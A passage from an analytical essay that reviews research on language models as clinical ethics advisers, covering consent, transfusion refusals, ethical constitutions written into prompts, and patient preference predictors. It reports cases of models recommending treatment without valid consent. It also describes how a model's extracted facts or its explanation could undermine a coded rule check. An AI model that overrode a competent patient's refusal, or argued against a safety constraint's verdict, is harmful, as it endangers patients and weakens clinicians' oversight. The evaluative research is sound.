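The physicians agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.77), and so did the models before the prompt changes (κ = 0.73). The models therefore tended to differ from the physicians on the same cases. A surgeon who checked one model against another would often have found that both gave an answer most of the physicians rejected.

The team improved agreement by adding worked examples, hints and reworded questions until no further change reduced the number of disagreements. They scored the new prompts on the same 44 cases and describe no separate test set. The later figures therefore measure how closely a prompt can be fitted to 44 known answers, and agreement on new cases would probably be lower.

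One published example shows how much the rewording could help. Rachel, who is nine, has broken her elbow at school and needs non-urgent surgery. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. The team then had ChatGPT refine the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because her guardian had to consent. But a clinician who knows to ask about consent has already spotted the problem. The first answer is more informative because Gemini went directly from the girl's best interests to permission to operate, a step that a duty to obtain consent is supposed to block.

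Even the tuned models disagreed with the physicians on four to six cases, about one in ten. Mugu and colleagues don't report results separately for the seven treatment refusals, so it is unclear whether the errors include advice to override a competent patient.

### Different models, different verdicts

Mitsuyama and colleagues put 60 dilemmas, three times each, to five newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B. They required a yes or no answer. A third of the dilemmas came from clinical practice, and the others concerned technology, research and public health. The typical scenario was only 18 words long.

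Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. On the 33 cases that involved autonomy, kappa was 0.48, and the models did not all agree on 18 of them. With so few cases, the difference between 0.48 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance.

Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model that answered yes 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others. In 13 cases it was the only model to disagree. The published splits imply that the other four models all agreed on 45 of 59 cases, excluding one that Claude declined to answer. The choice among the leading chatbots therefore matters less than the headline figure suggests, but they still split on about a quarter of the cases.

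Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no reference answers, so they measured variation, not correctness. Still, if every dilemma had one right answer, at least one model would be wrong in each of the 19 four-to-one splits and at least two in each of the eight three-to-two splits. At least 35 of the 295 verdicts, or 12%, would then be wrong. The true minimum is lower, because some of the dilemmas presumably have no single right answer.

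The surgeon could not have spotted an outlier by asking the same model again. Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, and so did Claude in every case it answered. The models' confidence ratings would not have helped either, because Llama-3-8B's average of 0.83 was in the middle of the range for the five models. Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In two of seven sampled cases where all five models answered no, reviewers judged that the main justifications differed materially. If one model opposes a transfusion because the woman refused it and another because blood carries a risk of infection, only the first model's reason would still apply if the blood were safer.

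### One answer where doctors are divided

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases where doctors disagree. Its benchmark, ValuePrism, contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want everything done, several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate, and hospital policy and the law permit either course. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from published cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

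Twenty-five American physicians chose between two options in each of 50 cases. They agreed only weakly (multi-rater κ = 0.244), and in 24 cases neither option received more than 70% of the votes. In January 2026 the team also gave each case to twelve models, ten times per model, with a setting that allows answers to vary.

To compare the spread of answers, the team used entropy. If a share *p* of the answers favour one option, then

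H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This measure is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. The median was 0 for eleven of the twelve models. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models because it sets one model asked ten times against 25 people asked once. A single doctor asked ten times would probably repeat himself too. But patients can see another doctor, and doctors on the same ward can argue. If a hospital installs one model, every family facing the choice about a premature baby is likely to hear the same side of the argument.

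The written explanations make this hard to notice. On average, a response mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with both sides counted equally, before recommending an option. A surgeon reading such a response would see a balanced discussion followed by a clear recommendation, with no hint that doctors had split 18 to 7.

Chandak and colleagues' original prompt required the models to choose an option. When they removed that instruction and retested ten of the models, about 99% of the responses still recommended one option. By comparison, the human ethics services that Fox and colleagues surveyed recommended a single best course in fewer than half their cases. Some of the gap arises because the vignettes offered only two options and made delay difficult. Still, a hospital that wants its adviser to escalate contested cases should not expect a language model to do so without being instructed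 to.

### How much weight does autonomy get?

ValuePrism also estimates which principles a decision-maker's choices favour. Physicians helped to label each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) each principle. Subtracting one option's labels from the other's gives a difference Δ for each principle, between −2 and +2. The method then finds the weights *w* that best predict the share *p* of answers favouring the first option:

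ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*ₐΔₐ + *w*ᵦΔᵦ + *w*ₙΔₙ + *w*ⱼΔⱼ

The subscripts stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Finally, Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The shares exaggerate the differences, so the last column below gives the equation's predicted chance of choosing autonomy when one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence and the other does the reverse.

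| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Chooses autonomy over beneficence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 29% |

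All twelve of the original models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than the lowest share for any individual physician, 16.7%. Chandak and colleagues emphasise that eight of the twelve models fell within the range of the physicians' overall profiles, but those profiles combine four principles and can obscure the consistent difference on autonomy. In place of autonomy, eight models gave beneficence a larger share than the physicians did, while Claude Opus 4.5 put most weight on avoiding harm and the other three on justice.

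GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team added in July 2026, is the newest model in any of the studies discussed here. Its autonomy share was twice that of GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases.

These numbers are tentative, partly because they depend on how the options were labelled. When eight physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time, and the new labels changed the top-ranked principle for half of the models. The set of models closest to the physicians changed less. The 25 physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals, so doctors elsewhere may weigh the principles differently.

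More important, ValuePrism cannot detect a constraint. The reviewing physicians often rejected draft cases because the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority settled them, and they would have rejected the bleeding woman's case on those grounds. In the cases that remained, other values could reasonably outweigh autonomy. The equation is also a weighted sum, so it would represent a doctor who never overrides a competent refusal as one who gives autonomy a large weight. A model with a share of 6% might still advise the surgeon correctly. But nothing in these results suggests that its training gave autonomy special protection, and a hospital would want to see that tested before relying on the model.

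### When the framing changes

Constraints should not depend on who is asking or who has the final say. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 208 vignettes about patients with rare diseases. The models had to pick one of two actions and reply with a single letter. In each vignette, the decision belonged to a committee, a medical team or an individual.

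The kind of action the models chose was strongly associated with who the decision-maker was, though Zhao and colleagues analysed this in detail only for the GPT models. Where autonomy was one of the two values at stake, the odds of choosing it were higher than when a committee decided: 5.7 times as high when an individual decided and 3.7 times as high when a medical team did. The researchers call this an "authority bias" and worry that the models reproduce existing hierarchies.

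The study found an association, but its design does not show that giving the decision to a committee biases the models' advice. The committee vignettes told different stories from the individual ones, and many were about sharing out scarce resources, where a patient's preference reasonably counts for less. Some of the association may therefore reflect good judgement. A test for bias would present the bleeding woman's case twice, changing only whether "the ethics committee must decide" or "the patient must decide". The advice should be identical in both versions, because a competent patient's refusal binds the committee as much as anyone else.

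All eleven models chose the option labelled as just more often than any other kind, in 57% to 70% of the vignettes that offered it. This usually meant dividing resources equally, and less often giving priority to the sickest patients. Zhao and colleagues did not have doctors answer the same vignettes, so it is unclear whether clinicians would have chosen differently.

Their results also conflict with those from ValuePrism on the point that matters most for the surgeon. When autonomy and beneficence clashed directly in the rare-disease vignettes, the models consistently chose autonomy. In ValuePrism, eleven of the twelve models gave beneficence the larger share. Some of the same researchers worked on both projects, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain the conflict. The two projects used different models, cases and labelling. A model seems to have no fixed ranking of the principles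 that a hospital could measure with one benchmark and rely on in a different kind of case.

Wording also has a small effect on the answers. Chandak and colleagues rewrote the morally important phrases in their vignettes without changing the meaning, and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer again. The models departed from their usual answer less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the original vignette was repeated. When the researchers reversed a phrase, for example so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, the figure rose to 23%. They take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not to surface wording, but about three quarters of the answers stayed the same after the reversal. The 23% covers phrases about all four principles, so it would be worth testing the effect of the patient's wishes separately.

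In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave four moral scenarios to three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). For each scenario they wrote three questions phrased in terms of duty. They translated the answers into formal logic with the help of another language model and human annotators, then checked every pair of answers for conflicts.

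They found conflicts in a quarter of the pairs, nine out of 36. Seven of the nine came from a single scenario, in which 78% of the pairs conflicted. In that scenario, a dying woman with dementia wakes each morning asking for her late husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One question described the lie as a breach of the universal duty to tell the truth, while another described telling the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

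That figure overstates the problem. In the pair of answers that Nokhiz and colleagues work through, the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences in one, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. They count this as a conflict because the two conditions do not mean the same thing, but a person could easily hold both views. Neither answer reaches a verdict on the lie, which is the more serious defect for an adviser.

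Clinicians rarely phrase their questions neutrally, though. One surgeon might ask whether he must stand by while a 45-year-old woman bleeds to death, and another might ask whether he may sedate a competent patient to give her blood she has refused. Both are asking about the same patient and need the same answer.

### Writing the duties into the prompt

The obvious remedy is for developers and hospitals to write an ethical policy, often called a constitution, that tells the model what its duties are. Some developers use one during training. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Chandak and colleagues quote, instructs them to weigh people's autonomy along with protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. These are prima facie duties in Ross's terms, because other considerations can outweigh them. A hospital cannot usually retrain a model, but it can put its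 own policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of policy on ten open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The researchers compared a plain prompt with three policies: the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". Each model answered 400 questions from an existing ethics benchmark and 400 clinical dilemmas, which Claude generated from textbook cases and the researchers filtered by hand.

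Answers score higher when they address more ethical considerations. A judge marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria for each of the four principles. For autonomy, the judge considers whether the answer respects the patient's right to decide, stresses giving her enough information, and takes her values and objections into account. The score for each principle is the average of its three marks, and the overall score is the average of the four principle scores.

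The other nine models acted as judges. Yang and colleagues checked them against three human annotators on 100 items and found a correlation of 0.76, close to the 0.79 among the annotators and well above the 0.59 for a single model acting as judge. This suggests that the marking is generally reliable, but the judges could still fail to mark down a habit that all ten models share, and Mugu and colleagues' results suggest that models do share some habits.

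Averaging the published scores for the clinical dilemmas over the ten models gives the following.

| Policy in the prompt | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Justice | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| AMA principles | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| WHO guidance | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.33 | 1.65 |

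The policies changed the autonomy and justice scores most, partly because those scores had the most room to rise. The AMA principles raised the autonomy score in all ten models. The "do no harm" prompt lowered it in eight, left one unchanged and raised one, while barely improving the score for avoiding harm. The average drop in autonomy is small, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a safety prompt is harmless. A model instructed to put avoiding risk first may treat a refusal of blood as one more risk to the patient.

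The averages also hide one model's failure. The WHO guidance gave most of the models their best overall score, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the clinical dilemmas from 1.57 to 1.25. Its scores fell on all four principles, so the model probably began giving poor answers in general rather than shifting its priorities, though Yang and colleagues do not explain the drop. The same guidance slightly raised the model's score on the other benchmark, from 1.70 to 1.72, so a hospital that had tested it only with general questions about ethics would have missed the problem.

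Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a policy separately for each model. Their procedure rejects any policy that lowers the score for any one principle by more than 0.1, then picks the remaining policy that scores highest on the principle the hospital cares about most. It needs little data, since a sample of 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as all 400 about nine times in ten. The procedure is sensible, and it would have rejected the WHO guidance for Llama-3-8B.

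It does not protect an individual patient, because every number in the procedure is an average. Imagine an answer that recommends sedating the bleeding woman and transfusing her. A judge should give it 0 for respecting her right to decide. If it also explained the risks thoroughly, discussed her faith with sympathy and earned full marks on the other three principles, it would score

(⁴⁄₃ + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 ≈ 1.83

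None of the ten models averaged more than 1.82 on the clinical dilemmas under any policy. A real judge would probably also mark such an answer down for harm, but no scoring rule makes a single breach of this kind an automatic failure.

### What a prompt can and cannot guarantee

A policy in the prompt can make good answers more common, as the AMA's principles did for autonomy, and those principles are easy to add. A narrower instruction, such as "never recommend treatment over a competent refusal", might work better than any of the broad documents Yang and colleagues tried. A hospital using a language model should include such an instruction in the prompt.

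But the instruction is only more text for the model to respond to, alongside the woman's age, her falling blood pressure and the surgeon's evident wish to save her. No part of the program checks the finished answer against the policy and blocks the answer if they conflict. Nor does any part check it against values that a developer instils through training. Both methods can make the model recommend force less often, but they can't show that it never will.

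The hospital also cannot rely on the model to flag cases beyond its competence, because it gives nearly the same answer each time it repeats a contested case, and its stated confidence stays high. Running several models and escalating the cases on which they disagree is more promising, because the twelve models in ValuePrism differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Chandak and colleagues caution that choosing the models for such a panel is itself a value judgement. Agreement among the models would also be weak evidence that they were right. The three models at the Mayo Clinic mostly agreed with each other but, before the prompt changes, matched the doctors on only 50% to 61% of the cases.

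A separate rule check like the one described in the previous section would supply what the prompt lacks. The surgeon confirms that the woman has capacity and refuses blood in all circumstances, and ordinary code then deletes every option that involves transfusing her. The language model can suggest options, explain the reasoning and answer his questions, but it cannot restore a deleted option.

The model could still undermine the check in two places. If it extracts the facts from the notes, it might record "refuses blood, tearful and frightened" as doubtful capacity, and the constraint would not apply. So a person should confirm the few facts that trigger a constraint. The model might also write an explanation that argues against the verdict, for example by dwelling on how many surgeons would find it impossible to let her die. The program should therefore print the verdict in fixed wording,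 and the hospital should test the explanations as well as the recommendations.

That test need not be large. A hospital could start from the transfusion case and vary the years of life at stake, who is said to have the final say, and the wording of the question. Five levels of benefit, three decision-makers and four wordings make 60 versions. Running each version ten times would give 600 answers, not many more than the 500 that Chandak and colleagues collected from each model. A single recommendation to transfuse the patient would count as a failure, whatever the average. The hospital should add matched cases in which the patient lacks capacity and nobody knows her wishes, since a model that always advised against treatment would otherwise pass. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

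## Which clinical decisions could it support?

A hospital can test an adviser on the transfusion case because most ethicists agree on the answer. It could not test advice about the last intensive care bed in the same way, because people disagree about who should get it. Four tests help to identify the decisions that suit an adviser:

1. The law and professional codes settle what the duty is.
2. Staff can record the relevant facts reliably.
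3. A person has time to review the advice before acting on it.
4. Somebody can correct a mistake afterwards.

An adviser can help with some decisions that fail one or two of these tests. It needs only a settled duty and reliable facts to rule out options that breach that duty, because the duty applies however little time the surgeon has. A recommendation among the remaining options should pass all four tests, but they apply to the recommended step, not to the whole case. For example, the bleeding woman's death would be irreversible, but a surgeon who speaks to her again in private loses only a few minutes. If the duty is unsettled and there is time to think, the adviser can set out the arguments without choosing between them. Otherwise, it should only escalate the case.

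The table gives typical answers, which a hospital would need to adjust to its local law.

| Decision | Duty settled? | Facts recordable? | Time to review? | Error correctable? | What the adviser could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent refusal | Yes | Mostly; capacity takes judgement | Sometimes only minutes | Often not | Check the duty; recommend another conversation |
| Consent in minors | Partly | Age yes, maturity less so | Usually | Depends on the treatment | Check who must consent; escalate disputes |
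| Advance directive | Yes, if it is valid and applies | Validity yes, meaning less so | Sometimes | Not if the patient dies | Check validity; set out arguments about meaning |
| Request for futile treatment | No | Odds partly, values no | Usually days | Only if treatment continues | Set out the arguments |
| Withdrawing life support, wishes unknown | The standard is; the answer is not | Rarely | Usually days | No | Set out evidence and arguments; escalate disputes |
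| Confidentiality | Yes, apart from some exceptions | Usually | Usually | Not after disclosure | Check the duty; recommend asking the patient |
| Involuntary psychiatric treatment | Procedure yes, ethics no | Poorly | Often hours | Partly | Only escalate |
| Scarce beds | No | Partly | Very little | Rarely | Check a published policy; otherwise only escalate |

This list can be checked for major omissions against *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed the arguments in 44 publications. The publications discussed five tools, and METHAD was the only one anybody had built. Three others would predict what patients who lack capacity would want, one of them only for resuscitation. The fifth would assess candidates for major surgery and try to reduce racial and economic bias in choosing them. Selection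 for surgery is missing from the table, but it raises much the same questions of fairness as allocating scarce beds. The other proposed use, teaching, is not a clinical decision. Only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research, so the review shows what people have proposed and disputed but provides little evidence of what works.

### Refusals, secrets and children

An adviser is best suited to decisions about what to do when a patient refuses treatment. The duty to respect a competent patient's refusal is clear, and the main fact in doubt is whether the patient has capacity, which a second clinician can assess.

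Confidentiality usually works in a similar way. If a patient's employer calls the ward to ask what is wrong with him, the adviser can rule out answering and recommend asking the patient. Some exceptions are simple enough to check against a list, such as a legal requirement to report certain infections. A person should decide the exceptions that depend on how much danger somebody is in, as with the man who would not tell his wife about his HIV.

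For children, the adviser can check who has to consent. Staff can record the child's age, the proposed treatment and who has parental responsibility, and checking these facts would have caught Gemini's mistake about the nine-year-old with the broken elbow. It is much harder to record whether a 15-year-old is mature enough to decide. In England, a child under 16 who understands a treatment well enough can consent to it, but a court can override the same child's refusal if her life is at risk. A 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness might therefore reason as well as the bleeding woman and still not have the same right to refuse blood. The adviser should escalate her case, because applying the adult constraint would get the law wrong, and applying only the law would skip an ethical question on which people disagree.

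### Advance directives

An adviser can check whether an advance directive is valid, but it is less able to tell whether the directive covers the present situation. A man who wrote "no machines" while dying of cancer may not have been thinking of a week on a ventilator after a car crash. The adviser can set out both readings, but somebody who knew him should help choose between them.

Staff may also struggle to find the directive or keep it accurate. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) lists problems with documenting patients' preferences, retrieving directives and applying them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several centres in which orders in the medical record matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. An adviser that read only the record would follow those orders even when they were wrong. It should show the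 wording and date of any instructions it finds, and ask whether anyone has heard the patient say something different.

Most patients have no directive at all.

### How well do relatives know what a patient would want?

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

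Surrogates are usually expected to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to follow the answer. A designer can build the moral claim into an adviser as a duty, but the adviser still needs an answer to the factual question, and the people who knew S best give opposite answers.

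Researchers test surrogates' predictions using people who have capacity, because unconscious patients cannot say whether a prediction is correct. They ask these people what they would want in imagined situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median of 71%, with a range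 of 33% to 100%.

These percentages can make surrogates look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who were asked about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right more often than the surrogates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18 on this question and slightly below zero on another.

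The evidence is mixed on whether talking about the subject beforehand helps. The review of 16 studies found no significant benefit. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which such conversations made surrogates less likely to say they did not know, apparently without making them more accurate. But a 1994 study in the dementia review linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely ignore their own. It suggests that different attitudes to risk may explain some of the errors. S's husband could sincerely try to report S's wishes and still describe what he would want for himself.

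Even a perfect memory of what S once said would not guarantee the right answer. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Any predictor, human or machine, is therefore likely to make a fair number of mistakes.

### Predicting from people like the patient

The patient preference predictor would estimate S's wishes from those of similar people. The idea dates from 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it in detail in 2014. A large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then relate their answers to traits such as age, sex, education, occupation and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists these among the traits that correlate with treatment preferences. If most young women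 with S's background said they would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the model would predict that she would refuse it too.

Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning patient preference predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

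The podcast Code & Cure, in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, says the partners were around 58% accurate. It adds that some partners answered "I don't know", so the size of the gap depends on how one counts those answers. The hosts were also struck that facts like age and sex predicted people's choices better than their stated values did.

This result is promising for a single question, but it does not show that the models could predict whether S would want tube feeding. As with the stroke drug, the 70.6% also needs comparing with a rule that predicts the more popular answer for everyone.

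Predictions based on group data can also reflect past injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which it attributes to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model that used ethnicity might be more accurate on average, but it would treat a Black woman's ethnicity as evidence that she wants resuscitation, even if she does not. Leaving ethnicity out could make the model less accurate for minorities in general. Medical records also tend to contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients, which makes the problem harder to detect.

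### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, partly to avoid relying on groups. It would take a language model and train it further on material by or about one person. They describe five versions:

- emails, blog posts, social media and past treatment decisions;
- the person's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments;
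- choices in specially designed experiments, perhaps presented as a game, that force trade-offs between things the person values;
- information from relatives and others close to the patient, probably collected after she loses capacity;
- any of these, added to a model already trained on population data.

The personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would predict which treatment a patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be about both. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more often.

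As of April 2026, the full P4 remained untested. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that they have not completed a detailed prototype. They point to the Swiss study as a preliminary relative of the P4, though it used different methods. Other recent tests are less direct:

| Test | What the model predicted | Result |
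| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and cancer treatment | Choices between two treatments | 70.5% correct |
| "Digital twins" | Survey answers of people who had each given over 500 others | 71.7% correct |
| Kidney allocation | Which patient a person would favour, after seeing 20 of the person's choices | Little or no systematic gain from the 20 choices |

Cheng reports the cancer result in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices*. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir describe a test of this kind in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*. It used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers derived from real choices about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences* that accuracy of around 70% came from data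 in which preferences were very similar. GPT-4 may therefore have learned what a typical patient wants, which is a different skill from recognising a patient with unusual preferences.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports 71.7% accuracy for digital twins, which are models of particular people. That is about 88% of the accuracy achieved by predicting people's later answers from their own earlier ones. People therefore matched their earlier answers only about 82% of the time, and a machine could not be expected to do much better. In support of the P4, Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. The digital-twin paper describes what appears to be the same study as reaching 86% of participants' own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers, that means about 69% of the model's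 predictions were correct.

In *Who Gets the Kidney* (2025), a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted about 82% of a person's other decisions when the person had to pick a patient. The examples contained enough information, but the language models did not use it. This is also discouraging for a P4, but does not rule it out, because these models only saw the examples in a prompt, whereas a P4 would undergo further training. The result suggests comparing any P4 with a much simpler program before paying for it.

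Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 is unnecessary if S once wrote an email about tube feeding, because her family can read it with more context than a model would preserve. If she never wrote anything relevant, the P4 is unhelpful, because its answer will be plausible but rest at best on what other people want. An example in Earp and colleagues' 2026 article partly supports this argument. In it, a P4 explains that a man named John had written to a friend, after the friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. A search tool could have found that email, which is the useful part of the explanation.

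The dilemma leaves out the possibility that S may have left hundreds of weak clues, none of which settles the question alone, and that a model might combine them better than her relatives could. Researchers could test this by recruiting people whose wishes differ from those of their demographic group and checking whether a P4 predicts their wishes better than the population model does. Until somebody has done this, software that finds, quotes and dates S's own statements is the safer choice.

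### Does a statistical guess respect the patient?

Some philosophers would object to a population model even if it predicted S's wishes correctly. They hold that a decision for her should rest only on reasons that she accepted or would have accepted, and other women's views about tube feeding were presumably not among those reasons. Using the model could mean treating her as an example of a type.

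Supporters of the P4 reply that it would use S's own writings. This answers the complaint about group data, at least if the prediction really depends on what she wrote. It does not answer the deeper complaint that autonomy means making one's own decisions, which is different from having one's preferences satisfied. Nobody would accept a surgeon predicting the bleeding woman's answer instead of asking her, even with a machine that was right 99% of the time.

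But S can no longer answer, and her husband cannot exercise her autonomy for her. He can only guess what she would want, and his own wishes may influence his guess. If a prediction is disrespectful because it is not her decision, so is his guess. A prediction lacks the authority of a decision, but it doesn't follow that doctors should ignore good evidence about what she wanted.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, in a comment that Earp and colleagues discuss, add that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, which requires a shared life rather than a language model. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. That is right when his situation matches the one he had in mind, but otherwise the reason matters. For example, if he wanted to spare his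 wife the burden of caring for him, and she has since died, his old preference may no longer apply.

Patients may also care who decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to leave decisions to their surrogates. The estimate is extremely uncertain (17% to 90%), and it rises to 71% without one outlying study. Still, S may have preferred her husband's mistaken judgement to a machine's correct one. The P4 is supposed to predict this kind of preference too, but hospitals would then be relying on a machine to tell them whether she would have accepted its use. Hospitals would do better to ask patients while they can still answer.

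*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests and would not use one. Many of those interviewed thought surrogates should control how the decision is made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care.

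### What the adviser should do with a prediction

An adviser should treat a prediction of what a patient would want as evidence, never as a refusal. If a model gives a 70% chance that a patient would reject tube feeding, doctors who follow it will be wrong for about three in ten such patients, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The rule against overriding refusals should apply only to what a patient said or wrote while she had capacity.

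Settling the disagreement in S's family is also the hardest use for a predictor, because its prediction would in effect decide the outcome. Critics quoted by Earp and colleagues say that a tool for settling such disputes should clearly outperform surrogates. The Swiss models may do so for resuscitation, but not yet for anything else. So for S, the adviser could check that the doctors have consulted everyone who knew her, gather her own statements, and set out the arguments for continuing and stopping. It could recommend continuing the feeding for a fixed period while the search goes on, because doctors can stop feeding later but cannot reverse her death. If the family still disagrees, it should escalate the case.

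Preference prediction would be much less troubling before a patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues credit Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style with suggesting that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. She would have time to review it and would make the decision herself. This use passes the tests that S's case fails, and it could prevent some cases like hers.

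### Requests for futile treatment

Suppose doctors want to stop ventilating an 88-year-old man whose organs are failing, and his daughter insists they continue. Such disputes are common. The review of very old patients in intensive care cites a study in which, in roughly a third of cases, clinicians disagreed with patients or surrogates about whether treatment was appropriate.

"Futile" can mean that a treatment will not work, or that it will work but the result is not worth having. Antibiotics for a virus are futile in the first sense, and doctors need not offer them. If a ventilator can keep a man alive for a few more weeks in intensive care, it works, and whether to continue it depends on how he would value those weeks. A doctor who calls the ventilator futile may be presenting a judgement about the man's life as a medical fact.

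When clinicians and family disagree about whether a treatment is worthwhile, an adviser could help by separating the chance of success from the judgement about whether the result would be worth having. It could prompt clinicians to state what the treatment is supposed to achieve, how likely that is, and who thinks the result would not be worthwhile. It should not pick a side, because METHAD did poorly on such cases and there is no agreed rule to check the answer against. Often the best option to offer the family is a trial of treatment with an agreed end date and agreed signs of improvement, which gives everyone time before deciding whether to continue or stop.

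### Involuntary psychiatric treatment

A man with psychosis believes that his neighbours are poisoning him and refuses medication. If he lacks capacity, his doctors must decide what is in his best interests. But mental health laws in some countries, including England, let doctors treat certain detained patients against their will even when they have capacity. An adviser programmed never to recommend overriding a competent refusal would rule out an option that the law allows. People seriously disagree about whether the law should treat mental illness differently from physical illness, and a hospital should not settle that disagreement through the way it programs an adviser.

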